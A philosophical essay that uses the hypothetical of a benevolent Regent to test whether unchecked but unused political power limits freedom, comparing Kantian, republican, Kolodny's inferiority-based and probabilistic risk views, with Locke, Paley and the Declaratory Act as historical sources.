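Love's answer implies that the Regent's capacity to infringe rights itself infringes a right. Acts such as assault can violate the right to freedom, but so can conditions that the law sets up, and Love's examples include slavery and undemocratic government. The Regent would infringe the editor's right to her press only by taking it, but she infringes the editor's right not to have a master for as long as she can take it. So a Kantian would deny that the Regent has respected every citizen's rights for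 thirty years.

The Regent has also been making laws all that time, so a Kantian can object to her decrees as well as to her unused powers. To separate the two, suppose she inherited an excellent legal code and has never changed it. Nobody lives under a law she made, but the code remains in force only because she leaves it alone. Love's argument still applies, because it is directed at anyone with the *power* to structure other people's rights.

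This ground also permits less than Pettit's. As Love describes him, Pettit wants institutions to reduce domination as far as possible. Suppose the Regent has freed many wives from their husbands' power and many workers from their employers', when no elected government would have. Pettit would have to weigh that against her power over everyone. A Kantian would not, because people's rights are not a quantity to maximise, and a relationship that violates the right to freedom is impermissible whatever else it achieves.

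### The charge of circularity

Valentini argues that Ripstein's theory goes round in a circle:

1. The right to freedom is the basis of all other rights.
2. It is the right to be one's own master, independent of the will of others.
3. Being independent means being able to use one's own means for one's own purposes, reliably unhindered by others.
4. One's own means and purposes are those one has a right to.
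5. So the right to freedom is the right to use and pursue what one has a right to, reliably unhindered by others.

Ripstein needs step 4, because otherwise police officers who stop a thief would violate the thief's independence. But with step 4, we have to know what rights people have before we can tell whether they are free, even though those rights were supposed to be derived from freedom. Valentini points out that Sam leaves John's independence intact only if we assume that people are entitled to whatever they gain in a free market, which is a controversial view about justice.

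Ripstein (2012), in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy*, replied that the apparent circle comes from misunderstanding what a Kantian right is, though he accepted that such rights are partly indeterminate. Love replies more specifically that the theory starts from people's capacity to choose their own ends, and asks what it would take for everyone to respect that capacity in everyone else. "Freedom" is the condition in which they do. On this view, being free and having one's rights respected are the same thing, so neither has to come first.

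Valentini's objection is strongest when applied to property, and it matters less for the Regent. If she jailed the editor, we would not need a theory of property to know whose body she was locking up. Where property rights are unclear, the Kantian complaint is about who gets to settle them.

A more serious difficulty, it seems, is that a definition of freedom that includes a right against unchecked rule will not persuade people who doubt premise 3, because they doubt that anyone has such a right. They need the underlying reason for it, which is respect for people's capacity to choose their own ends. But the Regent's subjects have been choosing their own ends for thirty years. They have instead lacked an equal part in making the rules, and to explain why one person may not make rules for everybody, Love appeals to a right to equality under law. Much of the Kantian case therefore seems to rest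 on equality. Kolodny thinks equality was the real concern of both Kantians and republicans all along.

### Kolodny on inferiority

Kolodny set out his theory in *The Pecking Order* (2023) and restates parts of it in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics. There he distinguishes three kinds of claim that people have on one another: claims to improvement, meaning that others should make their lives better; claims against invasion, chiefly of their bodies; and claims against inferiority. This division suits the Regent's case well. She has improved her subjects' lives and has not invaded anyone, so if they still have a complaint, it may be that they rank below her.

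Kolodny thinks inferiority comes from inequalities of power, authority or regard. One person may have power over another, or may have more power than the other over third parties. Regard includes respect, courtesy and a readiness to serve someone's interests, and it makes people inferior when others receive more of it for no good reason. Kolodny imagines a country that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, though both punishments deter equally well. Black citizens there have an obvious complaint about their status, even though nobody has gained any power to interfere with anyone.

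Only individual human beings can be superiors or inferiors in Kolodny's sense. He thinks it makes no sense to say that a person ranks below a corporation or a state, although she may rank below the officials who run it. A person in a caste system has many superiors, all from higher castes, while a person in bondage has one. The Regent's subjects are in this respect closer to bondage, since they all have the same woman as their superior.

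Many inequalities of power are harmless, and Kolodny explains this by what he calls tempering factors. An inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, covers only a few matters, is easy to escape, or holds between people who are equals in some deeper way. For example, a driving examiner has power over a candidate for only forty minutes and on a single matter. The Regent's power over her subjects has lasted thirty years and covers everything, and they can escape it only by emigrating.

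No state's power is brief or easy to escape, so Kolodny adds further tempering factors for governments. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University, lists them:

- Impersonal reasons (roughly, reasons that do not favour any particular person) justify the inequality of power.
- Officials use their power only for such reasons.
- Their decisions apply to themselves as well as to everyone else.
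- All citizens have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions.
- Officials answer to other citizens for how they use their power, and those citizens do not answer to the officials in the same way.

The Regent could meet the first three conditions if she obeys her own laws and her rule serves everyone. She fails the fourth because her opinion settles everything, and she is unaccountable because nobody can check or remove her. Kolodny leaves open whether a state must give its citizens equal influence to avoid subordinating them. If it need not, the strongest objection to the Regent is that she is unaccountable.

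### A Regent who regrets her power

Pettit accepts that inferiority is a genuine complaint, but denies that republicans were trying to describe it. He argues that words like "master" and "despot" refer to power over other people, and that high rank is only a likely result of having such power.

He also argues that Kolodny's theory makes it too easy for the powerful to put things right. As Pettit reads him, an inequality of power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses the power or endorses it, or the weaker party submits to it. The stronger party might endorse it by welcoming it, for example, or by accepting gifts meant to placate her. The weaker party submits by feeling afraid of the power or grateful for its restrained use. Pettit applies this to Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play. If inferiority is her problem, it is solved as long as her husband Torvald has nothing but goodwill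 towards her, and perhaps regrets the power that the law gives him, even if the law stays the same. Stranger still, Nora would have a duty to be defiant or indifferent, and could blame herself if she gave in.

Suppose the Regent hates her position. She sends back gifts, forbids statues of herself and tells every visitor that nobody should have such power. She stays only because she expects a civil war if she leaves. By Kolodny's criteria, she does not endorse her power.

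Pettit concludes too quickly that a change of heart like this would solve the problem. On his own description, any one of the three responses is enough to make someone inferior, so equality requires that all three be absent. The regretful Regent still uses her power whenever she issues a decree, and her subjects are likely to be grateful that she uses it so gently. Price thought people owe gratitude to a benefactor, but if Kolodny is right, gratitude for the gentle use of unequal power is itself a way of submitting to it. Her regret therefore does not make her subjects her equals.

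Suppose, though, that the dictator hands lawmaking to an elected assembly and retires. The army would still obey her and the constitution still lets her overrule the assembly, but she never does, and after some years her subjects neither fear her nor feel grateful to her. Nobody is using the power, endorsing it or submitting to it, so on Pettit's reading of Kolodny, nobody is inferior to her any more. According to Pettit's own theory, however, her subjects are as dominated as before. A Kantian would say that she is still everyone's master, because the assembly makes law only as long as she allows it.

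Kolodny could resist this result in two ways. He could deny that inferiority has to show up in anyone's conduct or feelings. Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a 2025 dissertation that cites Kolodny on this point, observes that people who discovered a hidden inequality of power would sometimes complain about the period before they discovered it. That sounds right, but if the mere existence of the power is enough, Kolodny's complaint against the retired Regent becomes very hard to distinguish from Pettit's. He could instead object to the Regent's constitution, which puts one woman above everybody else as publicly as unequal punishments put one race above another. This seems the better reply, but it would not work if her power rested only on the army's loyalty and no law mentioned her.

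Other philosophers have tried to bring the two theories together. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections to republicans lose their force if domination requires a lasting, structural inequality of power, as Dorothea Gädeke proposes. Kolodny answers that a theory of that kind is really about social hierarchy. He calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about hierarchy and about being safe from invasion.

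If Kolodny is right, people who object to the retired Regent must be worried either that she will come back and invade their rights or that she ranks above them. By assumption she will not invade their rights, and in daily life nobody treats her as a superior, so he could reasonably say that there is nothing left to object to. Pettit and the Kantians have to insist that there is, and the retired Regent is the purest example of the unused power that is objectionable according to premise 3. Kolodny's theory supports a more modest objection, to rulers who actually govern alone and whose subjects know it and respond to it. This objection applies to the Regent during her thirty years in power and to practically every possible benevolent dictator.

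## Is the objection really about the risk of abuse?

Kolodny's verdict on the retired dictator points to a simpler reply to the whole argument, which is that unused power may matter only because its holder might use it. On this view, people who say they object to the Regent's power in itself are really worried about what she or her successor may do with it. They find it hard to believe in a ruler who will never abuse her position, so they keep worrying about abuse even after agreeing to set it aside. If the reply is right, premise 3 is false, and the only remaining objection to benevolent dictators is the ordinary one that they may become corrupt or have bad heirs.

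In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), William Paley, an English clergyman and early utilitarian, accepted that people commonly use "liberty" to mean security, so that a free people has no oppressive laws and is in little danger of getting them. But he thought that writers who defined liberty as living only under laws one has consented to had confused liberty with its safeguards. In his view, consent was valuable because it made oppressive laws less likely. He concluded that if a despot's edicts were as likely as an assembly's resolutions to serve the people's welfare, absolute government would be "no less free than the purest democracy".

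Paley is harder for republicans to answer than Berlin, because he compares governments by what they are likely to do rather than by what they have done so far. Price complained that the subjects of a mild despot enjoy their liberty only by accident. Paley can agree and call those subjects unfree even while the despot leaves them alone, since they may lose their liberty if he changes his mind or is replaced. He denies only that people lack anything when their liberties are as safe as anyone else's.

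### Where Locke argues from likely abuse

Some of the best-known English arguments against absolute rule come from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Several sound like premise 3, but most depend on what an absolute ruler is likely to do.

In section 17, Locke argues that anyone who tries to get another man into his absolute power puts himself into a state of war with him. His reason is that such a person would probably use the other man as he pleased, and even kill him if he felt like it, not that being in someone's power is bad regardless of the consequences. Locke calls freedom the "fence" to his preservation, so he treats anyone who takes it away as a threat to his life. In section 18, he justifies killing a thief who has not yet hurt anybody on the same grounds, since the victim has no reason to suppose that someone who takes away his liberty will stop there. In both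 sections, the attempt to gain power is evidence of bad intentions. There is no such evidence against a Regent who inherited her position as a child and has harmed nobody in thirty years.

In section 137, Locke argues that people who set up governments could not have meant to give a ruler absolute arbitrary power, because they would have disarmed themselves and armed him. This is a point about what the ruler is able to do, and it is true of even the kindest ruler. But Locke then explains that people would be worse off because a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men is in a much worse condition than a man exposed to 100,000 separate individuals. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than other people's, and his force is 100,000 times stronger.

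If each of the 100,000 individuals has a one in a thousand chance of turning violent this year, about a hundred of them will, and their neighbours can fight them off one at a time. If the commander has the same one in a thousand chance, the year will almost certainly be peaceful, but nobody could resist him if he did turn violent. This is a sound reason to fear concentrated power, but only if there is some chance that the commander will turn violent. Locke's remark that nobody can be sure of the commander's will also has less force against the Regent, whose thirty-year record is some evidence that her will is better than most.

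Locke comes closest to premise 3 in section 138, where he writes that people have no real property in something that another person can by right take from them at pleasure. This is true even if the other person never takes it. But Locke then says there is little to fear from assemblies whose members return to being ordinary subjects, whereas a single ruler or a permanent assembly is likely to seek more wealth. Section 22 is similarly mixed. Locke describes freedom there as not being subject to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary will of another man". The first three adjectives describe an unpredictable will, and the Regent's will is predictable, so only "arbitrary" applies to her.

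Locke defines ownership by what other people *can* do, and to that extent he supports premise 3. But Paley could accept most of Locke's reasons for rejecting absolute power.

### Freedom as a matter of likelihood

Modern philosophers have developed Paley's idea into a theory of freedom. In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson imagine that a city ordinance forbids them to paint their house white, as they would like to. In the passage that Goldwater quotes, they point out that the ordinance affects their freedom long before a constable knocks on the door with handcuffs, so freedom cannot depend only on actual interference. But they think it would be premature to take fright whenever a constable might possibly appear, without first finding out how likely that is. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action". They call this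 position probabilism and its republican rival, on which any possible impediment counts, possibilism.

Goldwater's wider notion of interference covers the ordinance, which is already law, but not the Regent's subjects, who face only the possibility that she will one day forbid attacks on the budget.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have worked out the most detailed version of the risk view. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain its two main ideas in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. One is that a person's freedom depends on which actions she can combine. Suppose an ordinary dictator closes any newspaper that attacks him. An editor can attack him in January or publish in February, but she cannot do both. Carter and Kramer measure freedom by the sets of actions a person can perform together, so they count her as less free even if she always praises the dictator and he never touches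 her paper.

The other idea is that interference reduces a person's freedom in proportion to its probability. The relevant probability is how likely someone would be to stop her if she tried to act. If editors are too frightened to criticise a dictator, he may not close a single newspaper for decades, but an editor who did criticise him would very probably lose her newspaper.

The risk view lets Carter and Kramer agree with republicans about nearly all real cases, including those of people who have to flatter the powerful. The slave of a kind master is less free than other people, because his master may change his mind, sell him, or die and leave him to someone worse. Kramer adds that the best way to make the use of oppressive power unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating it. Someone who holds the risk view therefore has excellent reasons to oppose dictatorship in practice.

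Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that two theories could agree in this way because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. We cannot tell which from the cases of ordinary masters and despots, who have unchecked power and are fairly likely to use it. The Regent is a useful case because she has unchecked power but is unlikely to use it.

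### Two governments and a newspaper

For the sake of a comparison, suppose that the Regent's goodness is not quite certain. In any given year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that she will close a particular newspaper. In a neighbouring constitutional state, with elections and independent courts, the chance is 1 per cent. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that the paper closes at some point in thirty years is

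- under the Regent, 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent;
- in the constitutional state, 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

Anyone who judges by this risk alone must say that the editor is freer under the Regent.

People who hold the risk view can soften this result. The Regent's 0.1 per cent might be the chance that she turns against the press as a whole and closes every paper at once. If each country has a hundred newspapers, there is a 97 per cent chance that all the Regent's papers survive the thirty years and a 3 per cent chance that none do. In the constitutional state, if the closures are independent of one another, about 26 papers will close and about 74 will remain. Losing the last newspaper in a country may be so much worse than losing the first 26 that the constitutional state is the better bet. Locke made the same point about the commander of 100,000 men. But it is still a point about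 risk, and it no longer applies if the Regent would only ever close papers one at a time.

They can also ask how anyone could know that the Regent's figure is so low. A newspaper has a 97 per cent chance of surviving thirty years if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, but still a 74 per cent chance if it is 1 per cent. If the editor first thought these two figures equally likely for the Regent, her paper's survival should raise her confidence in the lower one only to about 57 per cent. She would learn more from other papers' survival, though not much more if the danger is a single change of heart that would affect them all. A good record is therefore surprisingly weak evidence that a ruler is safer than a constitution. This is a strong argument against trusting real dictators, and Paley could use it, but the example stipulates that the Regent is safer.

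What can a person who cares about capacity say? It helps to divide the yearly risk into two parts:

chance of closure = chance that the rulers want it × chance that they succeed if they want it

The Regent almost never wants to close the paper but would certainly succeed if she tried, so the chance that she closes it in a given year is 0.001 × 1, or 0.001. Suppose that in the constitutional state some minister wants to close it every other year and the courts stop him 98 times out of 100. The chance there is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. People who hold the risk view compare these products. Republicans look mainly at the second number in each product, which measures how well the editor is protected against rulers who have turned against her. By that standard, the editor is far safer in the constitutional state.

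This is a real difference between the two governments, but it does not show that the editor would be better off in the constitutional state. If she most wants her newspaper to survive, she should move to the Regent's country. Staying would make sense only if having nobody above the law were worth an extra 23 percentage points of risk, which is a lot for a newspaper to accept. Republicans do not have to advise her to stay, because Premise 3 implies only that she would have something to object to after she moved.

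They may also ask what the 1 per cent consists of. If these closures are wrongful and the courts let them stand, ministers have some unchecked power, and the objection to the Regent partly applies to the constitutional state too. If the paper closes because it lost a fair libel case under a law that the voters control, republicans would say that the state has interfered with the editor without dominating her, though she loses her newspaper in either case.

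A fairer test makes the risks equal. Suppose that in a second constitutional state, a minister wants to close the paper only one year in twenty, and the courts again stop him 98 times out of 100. The yearly risk is now 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent, the same as under the Regent. If only risk matters, the editor has no reason to prefer either country. Many people would prefer the constitutional state, but perhaps because they find an estimate about courts easier to trust than one about a single woman's intentions. Someone who fully accepted both estimates might even prefer the Regent's country, because nobody in office there wants to silence them. The example therefore supports premise 3 only weakly.

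### Being able to interfere and coming to be able

Republicans need a reason to object to the ruler's capacity to infringe rights, apart from the risk that the ruler will use it. The argument about flattering a doorkeeper was one attempt to give such a reason, and Pettit made another in his 2008 reply to Goodin and Jackson. He called his answer bounded probabilism, and Bryan (2021) summarises it in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. On this view, if an agent already has arbitrary power over people, their freedom requires protection from even the possibility that she will use it. If nobody has such power yet, republicans should be concerned only in proportion to the likelihood that somebody will get it.

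Pettit developed this distinction in September 2026, in reply to Kolodny. Kolodny had called republicans possibilists and accused them of complaining that "there is some counterfactual world" in which a powerful person treats them badly. Pettit answers that "possible" covers two situations. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone if she decides to, or merely possible *that* an agent with this ability will one day appear, or that an existing agent will gain the resources she now lacks.

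A general in the constitutional state might stage a coup in ten years and close newspapers. This gives editors there a reason to worry, and the more likely a coup is, the stronger the reason. The Regent's subjects have a similar reason, since she might close their papers. According to Pettit, they also have a second reason, which is that they are already in her power. A lower probability of abuse weakens the first reason but not the second, because the Regent is just as able to close a newspaper whether the chance that she will is one in ten or one in a million.

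An ability is a fact about the actual world, which gives republicans a good answer to the accusation that they care about imaginary worlds. A pianist is able to play the piano even while asleep, and the Regent is able to close a newspaper even while she is out for a walk. Kolodny himself accepts that having power over someone depends on what one can do to her as well as what one does.

But Pettit's distinction does not answer Paley, who never denied that the Regent has this power, only that it matters apart from its likely use. Pettit writes that people have every reason to worry about such a power even if its use is unlikely, and that they will presumably worry more as its use becomes more likely. Paley would also predict that worry grows with the likelihood of use, and the claim that people have reason to worry even when use is unlikely only repeats premise 3. Pettit has identified something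 real that the complaint could be about, but he has not shown that it is worth complaining about.

Pettit's line between the two kinds of possibility is also less sharp than it looks. Kramer argues that whether a person can acquire arbitrary power is always a matter of more and less probable, never of possible and impossible. If a prime minister could suspend press freedom after one vote in a loyal parliament, it is hard to say whether she can already close newspapers or could only gain the ability to. The natural way to decide is by how difficult it would be for her. Difficulty comes in degrees, but it differs from improbability. A gentle nurse could very easily slap a baby but is very unlikely to, while winning a lottery is difficult for people who try every week. So Pettit can admit borderline cases without turning his theory into a theory of risk.

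Pettit's view of ignorance raises a more awkward problem. He holds that a person who has the means to interfere but does not know it has no power of interference. Suppose the Regent's lawyers once slipped a clause into the legal code that lets her close any newspaper with a signature. She had no such power before, and she has not read the clause. On Pettit's account, she does not dominate the editors until she reads it. When she does, they lose some of their freedom, though she has no wish to use the clause and the chance of closure has barely changed. This fits the ordinary meaning of "able", since someone who does not know the combination to a safe cannot open it, while an honest person who knows it can. But Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint. Pettit thinks this is irrelevant, but republicans dismiss the Regent's kindness as a protection because it depends entirely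 on what is in her mind, and so does her ignorance.

### Kitchen knives and a hidden missile

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, try to keep the republican concern with unused power but reject the republican view that only arbitrary interference counts against freedom. They think that view makes the definition of freedom depend on moral judgements, so they count even a just law that citizens control as a constraint. They still accept that freedom requires the *robust* absence of constraints, meaning that constraints must be absent both in the actual world and in a range of nearby possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. In some of these worlds the Regent is in a worse mood, and a constraint on the editor there makes the editor unfree even if it is extremely improbable.

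*Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016), a commentary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains how freedom as independence fills a gap among existing theories. Republicans want robust protection, but only from arbitrary interference. Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin also counted only morally objectionable constraints as sources of unfreedom, but they considered only constraints in the actual world. Hardly anyone had defended a robust theory without a moral element.

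Carter and Shnayderman argue that there was a good reason for the gap, because in List and Valentini's sense nobody is ever free. Waiters can poison their customers, and drivers can run over pedestrians. They rewrite List and Valentini's passage about a slave whose master is in an easygoing mood, replacing the slave with Mark, a man who wants to take a nap. Mark's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Whether she does depends only on her decision, just as the slave's treatment depends only on his master's. If the slave is unfree however unlikely his master is to interfere, then Mark is not free to take a nap.

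List and Valentini might reply that the law permits the master to interfere but does not permit Mark's wife to stab him. Carter and Shnayderman answer that this reply would contradict List and Valentini's own test for constraints, which is whether a constraint needs justification. An illegal stabbing needs justification at least as much as a legal whipping. The reply would also have strange results in other cases, because the law often permits people to get in one another's way. For example, Mark's neighbour is legally allowed to mow the lawn in the afternoon, even if it keeps Mark awake.

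This seems a decisive objection to freedom as independence, at least if one improbable threat is enough to make a person unfree. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) agrees that freedom as independence is impossible. He is less sure that republican freedom is impossible, because republicans have not made clear how much protection they require.

Pettit has an answer about the knife. Power is arbitrary only if its holder can use it with impunity, and Mark's wife would probably go to prison, while the Regent would not. But some murderers escape, and even a dictator runs some risk that a subject will take revenge. If any chance of punishment ended impunity, no real dictator would dominate anyone, and if only certain punishment did, everybody would dominate everybody else. Republicans therefore have to ask how likely punishment is, and they disagree with Carter and Kramer about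 which probabilities affect freedom. Unlike republicans, Carter and Kramer count the chance that the Regent will want to close the paper.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus designed a case in which the threat is unlikely and unchecked. He imagines that a former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because maintaining them was his hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, and the missiles did not affect how he lived. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave the missiles up.

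Some republicans try to exclude the general's case by requiring that domination involve a social relationship between the dominator and the dominated. Bryan rejects this requirement, because people can be at someone's mercy without knowing that he exists, and concludes that the general did make people less free. He makes this conclusion easier to accept by changing the purpose of the robustness test. He thinks we should use it to judge whether a society's institutions protect people's status as citizens, not to measure directly each person's freedom to choose. On this view, the general's hobby reveals a serious gap in the control of weapons.

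It certainly does, but the obvious reason to close the gap is that the next general may behave differently. The same reason applies to fixing a constitution that doesn't protect newspapers from the Regent. The natural reason to test institutions by asking how they would work under a bad ruler is that there may be one someday. Bryan's proposal makes the republican theory more sensible, but also easier for Paley to accept.

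Dorothea Gädeke describes a related dilemma in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*. Defining domination as the capacity to interfere includes far too much to describe its social reality, but narrowing the definition by returning to interference loses what was distinctive about domination. The Regent's power is public, legal and part of everyday life, unlike the general's, so a definition that includes her is not too broad for that reason. But she differs from the general because of her place in society, and that difference does not depend on possible worlds.

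### As the probability approaches zero

The dispute comes down to one term in a simple sum. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a ruler uses her power against someone and *h* the harm she would do. The complaint against her is then

complaint = *K* + *h* × *p*

where *K* is whatever is objectionable about being in her power even if she never uses it. Pettit's claim is that *K* is greater than zero, and Paley's is that it is zero. As *p* falls, the second term shrinks towards nothing. At one in a million per year, the thirty-year risk to the newspaper is only 0.003 per cent, so any serious complaint would have to come from *K*. (A ruler who could not abuse her power at all is a different case, because it is not clear that she would still have the ability.)

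Treating *K* as a separate term has an advantage over the stricter claim that any unchecked power makes people completely unfree. Carter and Shnayderman point out that if the possibility of interference took away all of a slave's freedom, a cruel master could take away no more than a kind one. With two terms, the cruel master is clearly worse. The sum also explains a case that List and Valentini use, the USA Patriot Act, which gave the American government wide powers against suspected terrorists. Carter and Shnayderman object that, on List and Valentini's theory, the Act reduces the freedom of a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota as much as that of a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. With two terms, we can say that both men are subject to the same power but that the student has much more to fear from it.

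Carter and Shnayderman accept that *K* is zero, and therefore that a slave could be virtually as free as anybody else if his master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere with him, to sell him or give him away, or to die without arranging for his freedom. They call this scenario mind-bogglingly unrealistic, partly because the master would still be choosing, for reasons known only to herself, not to free him now. The same suspicion applies to dictators. A ruler who would never close a newspaper loses little by letting a court forbid her to close one, so her refusal is a reason to think that *p* is higher than she claims. Only a ruler with a good excuse, such as the threat of civil war, can keep unchecked power without casting doubt on her intentions.

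It is therefore hard to find out what people think about *K*, since they almost never encounter unchecked power they have no reason to fear. A smaller example may be easier to judge. Suppose the editor discovers that a neighbour has had a copy of her front-door key for thirty years. He has never used it, and she is rightly certain that he never would. Most people would still want the key back. Paley could explain this by saying the neighbour should not have copied it without asking. This is plausible, because the complaint largely disappears if she gave him the key herself.

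But if she gave him the key, she can normally ask for it back or change the lock, so his power over her house is not unchecked. Suppose instead that she agreed never to do either. He is as trustworthy as before and a burglary is no more likely, but many people would now feel some discomfort about the arrangement. If they are right to feel it, *K* is greater than zero. There is hardly any danger, so their discomfort must come from the fact that she can no longer insist on keeping him out of her own house and has to rely on his not wanting to come in. The Regent's subjects are in this position with everything they have. A reader who feels no discomfort about the key, however, has no reason here to accept premise 3 and can agree with Paley that a sufficiently reliable Regent takes nothing from anyone.

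## What must a constitution do to take the power away?

People who object to unchecked power want a constitution to put certain acts out of the Regent's reach, or at least make them very difficult for her, whatever she wants. The editor whose neighbour has her front-door key would feel better if he gave it back or she changed the lock. A second promise never to use it would not help much, because he would still have the key. Similarly, the Regent's good record cannot limit what she is able to do, and according to an old argument it may even make things worse.

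### Good princes and their successors

The argument comes from Locke's chapter on prerogative, a ruler's power "to act according to discretion, for the public good" where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. Locke thought every well-designed government needed some of it, because legislatures are slow and not always in session, and nobody can write laws for every accident. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

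Locke observed that people seldom question this power while a ruler uses it for their good. In England, he wrote, the wisest and best princes always had the most prerogative, because their subjects could see what they were doing and let them extend it as they pleased. He repeated a saying that nothing has endangered a people's liberties more than the reign of a good prince, because later rulers claimed as a right of their office whatever the good princes had done with the people's silent permission. Restoring the old limits sometimes took public disorder.

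Good government may leave a ruler's office more powerful than bad government would. Suppose the Regent closes a theatre without a hearing because its roof is about to fall in, and everyone is grateful. Forty years later, her successor closes a theatre because he dislikes the play, and his lawyers cite her order as a precedent. A bad ruler could not easily have set that precedent, because people would have resisted him.

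This is an argument about risk, and it would not apply to a Regent who lived forever. Locke says that a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative", and that it is reasonable for people not to set limits on rulers who keep to the public good. He comes close here to denying premise 3. But he also asks who is to judge whether a ruler is using prerogative properly. He answers that if the legislature meets only when the ruler summons it, there is no judge on earth, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which means taking up arms. He says this will not cause constant disorder, because people will not rebel until the majority feels the abuse. An editor whose newspaper the Regent closed would therefore have a right to resist but, alone, no chance of success. So a constitution must at least provide a judge on earth to decide whether the ruler has abused his power.

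Trusting good princes also requires people to recognise them. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) call the difficulty of doing so the executive's dilemma of credibility. A public-spirited leader cannot easily prove his motives, because a badly motivated leader can say the same things and give plausible reasons for his policies. Voters may therefore refuse a good leader the discretion they would like him to have. A ruler's promise is thus weak evidence of his intentions, and even perfect evidence would not reduce his power.

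Pettit distinguishes two ways officials might meet Kolodny's conditions for a state that does not make its citizens inferior, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons. A constitution might force officials to meet the conditions, or they might meet them because they think it right. Pettit suspects that Kolodny means the second. The Regent already meets several of the conditions by choice, but this has not reduced her power.

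### The complaint about the Declaratory Act

George III approved the repeal of the Stamp Act and the passage of the Declaratory Act on the same day, 18 March 1766, according to *The Declaratory Act*, a page on the history website Our American Revolution. The Act describes the colonies as "subordinate unto, and dependent upon" the Crown and Parliament of Great Britain, and declares void every colonial vote or resolution that denies or even questions Parliament's power to bind the colonies. The Act itself cost the colonists no money. Parliament had also cut the duty on molasses to a penny a gallon, which the colonists generally paid.

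Nine years later, after new taxes and the first battles of the war, the Second Continental Congress issued *A Declaration by the Representatives of the United Colonies of North America* (1775) to explain why the colonies had taken up arms. It listed many injuries, including taxation without consent, the loss of jury trials and the quartering of soldiers in peacetime. Congress then asked why it should detail them when a single statute declared that Parliament had a right to bind the colonies in all cases: "What is to defend us against so enormous, so unlimited a power?" Congress complained that the colonists had not chosen a single member of Parliament and had no control or influence over any of them. The members were also exempt from the laws they made for America, and any revenue they raised there would lighten their own taxes.

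Congress regarded the claim to unlimited power as a grievance in its own right, and perhaps the greatest one. But it is hard to say how much of that grievance was fear of abuse, because Congress also wrote that eleven years of Parliament's conduct had left no doubt about what submission would lead to, and its point about lighter taxes in Britain concerns Parliament's motive for abusing the power.

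In 1776 Price tried to take fear out of the argument by asking his readers to suppose that Britain was the seat of liberty and virtue, and that able and independent men governed it with wisdom and justice. He then asked who was to judge whether Britain governed the colonies fairly, and who could guarantee that it always would. Only the second question is about risk. The Declaratory Act had already answered the first by making Parliament the judge, since it declared void any resolution in which a colonial assembly questioned Parliament's power. This clause did as much to make the power unchecked as the more famous "in all cases whatsoever", because it left the colonists no lawful way to dispute it.

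### Three powers of a state

Pettit's 2026 paper distinguishes three powers that a state may have over its citizens, and proposes a different remedy for each.

A state has *corralling* power if it can force people to live within its borders or keep them there against their will. Pettit regards it as a historical necessity that everybody has to live under some state, and he doesn't blame any particular state for this. But a state that forbids its citizens to leave is corralling them, and the remedy is for the constitution to ban such laws and for the citizens themselves to uphold the ban. This protection is modest, because other states may refuse to admit the editor, and even if one lets her in, she will have left her readers behind.

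A state that lets people leave may still have *discriminatory* power, the power to treat any individual as it likes, without treating like cases alike. The remedy is the rule of law. Laws must be generally worded and fairly stable, different agencies must interpret them the same way, and people must be able to know, understand and follow them. Under these rules the Regent could not issue a decree closing one newspaper by name. But if she chose the judges, she could find one to rule that this newspaper, unlike the others, was a fire hazard. Pettit therefore thinks the rule of law probably requires separate authorities that check one another, and at least independent courts.

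Even then the state may have *discretionary* power, the power to choose whatever general laws it likes. It could, for example, pass a law that treats all editors alike by closing every newspaper in the country. Pettit's remedy is popular control, which takes two forms. The people elect their lawmakers and keep watch over other public appointments. Individuals and groups can also contest what the government does, in the courts, in the media or in the streets.

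None of this ensures that a citizen will get her way. If the government decides to build a prison behind her house, she loses, just as she might have lost under the Regent. Pettit therefore needs to explain why she is not equally at the mercy of the people who made the decision. He proposes a "tough-luck test", under which a system of popular control is good enough if even people who are unhappy with a decision have good reason to think that it was just tough luck, and not necessarily the result of ill will or indifference towards them.

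A decision can pass the test even if some official disliked the woman, provided that the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway. It can also pass even if she wrongly believes that the official's dislike was decisive. When a decision passes, she can still go on campaigning to have the prison moved.

Pettit means the test for systems in which citizens share control more or less equally, and it concerns what the system would have produced without the officials' hostility. The Regent seems to pass only on a quick reading. If she builds a prison behind the editor's house, the editor can call it tough luck because she has thirty years of evidence that the Regent bears her no ill will, but all that evidence concerns the Regent's character. It therefore seems best to ask the opposite question as well, whether hostile officials could have put the prison there out of hostility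 alone. In a well-designed democracy they would have needed a planning case that survived a public inquiry and a court, whereas the Regent would have needed only to give the order.

### Are known rules enough?

Republicans disagree about whether all three remedies are necessary. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that power is arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned do not reliably constrain it. If such rules do constrain it, the power is not arbitrary, whoever wrote them. Pettit also requires that the people subject to the power control it.

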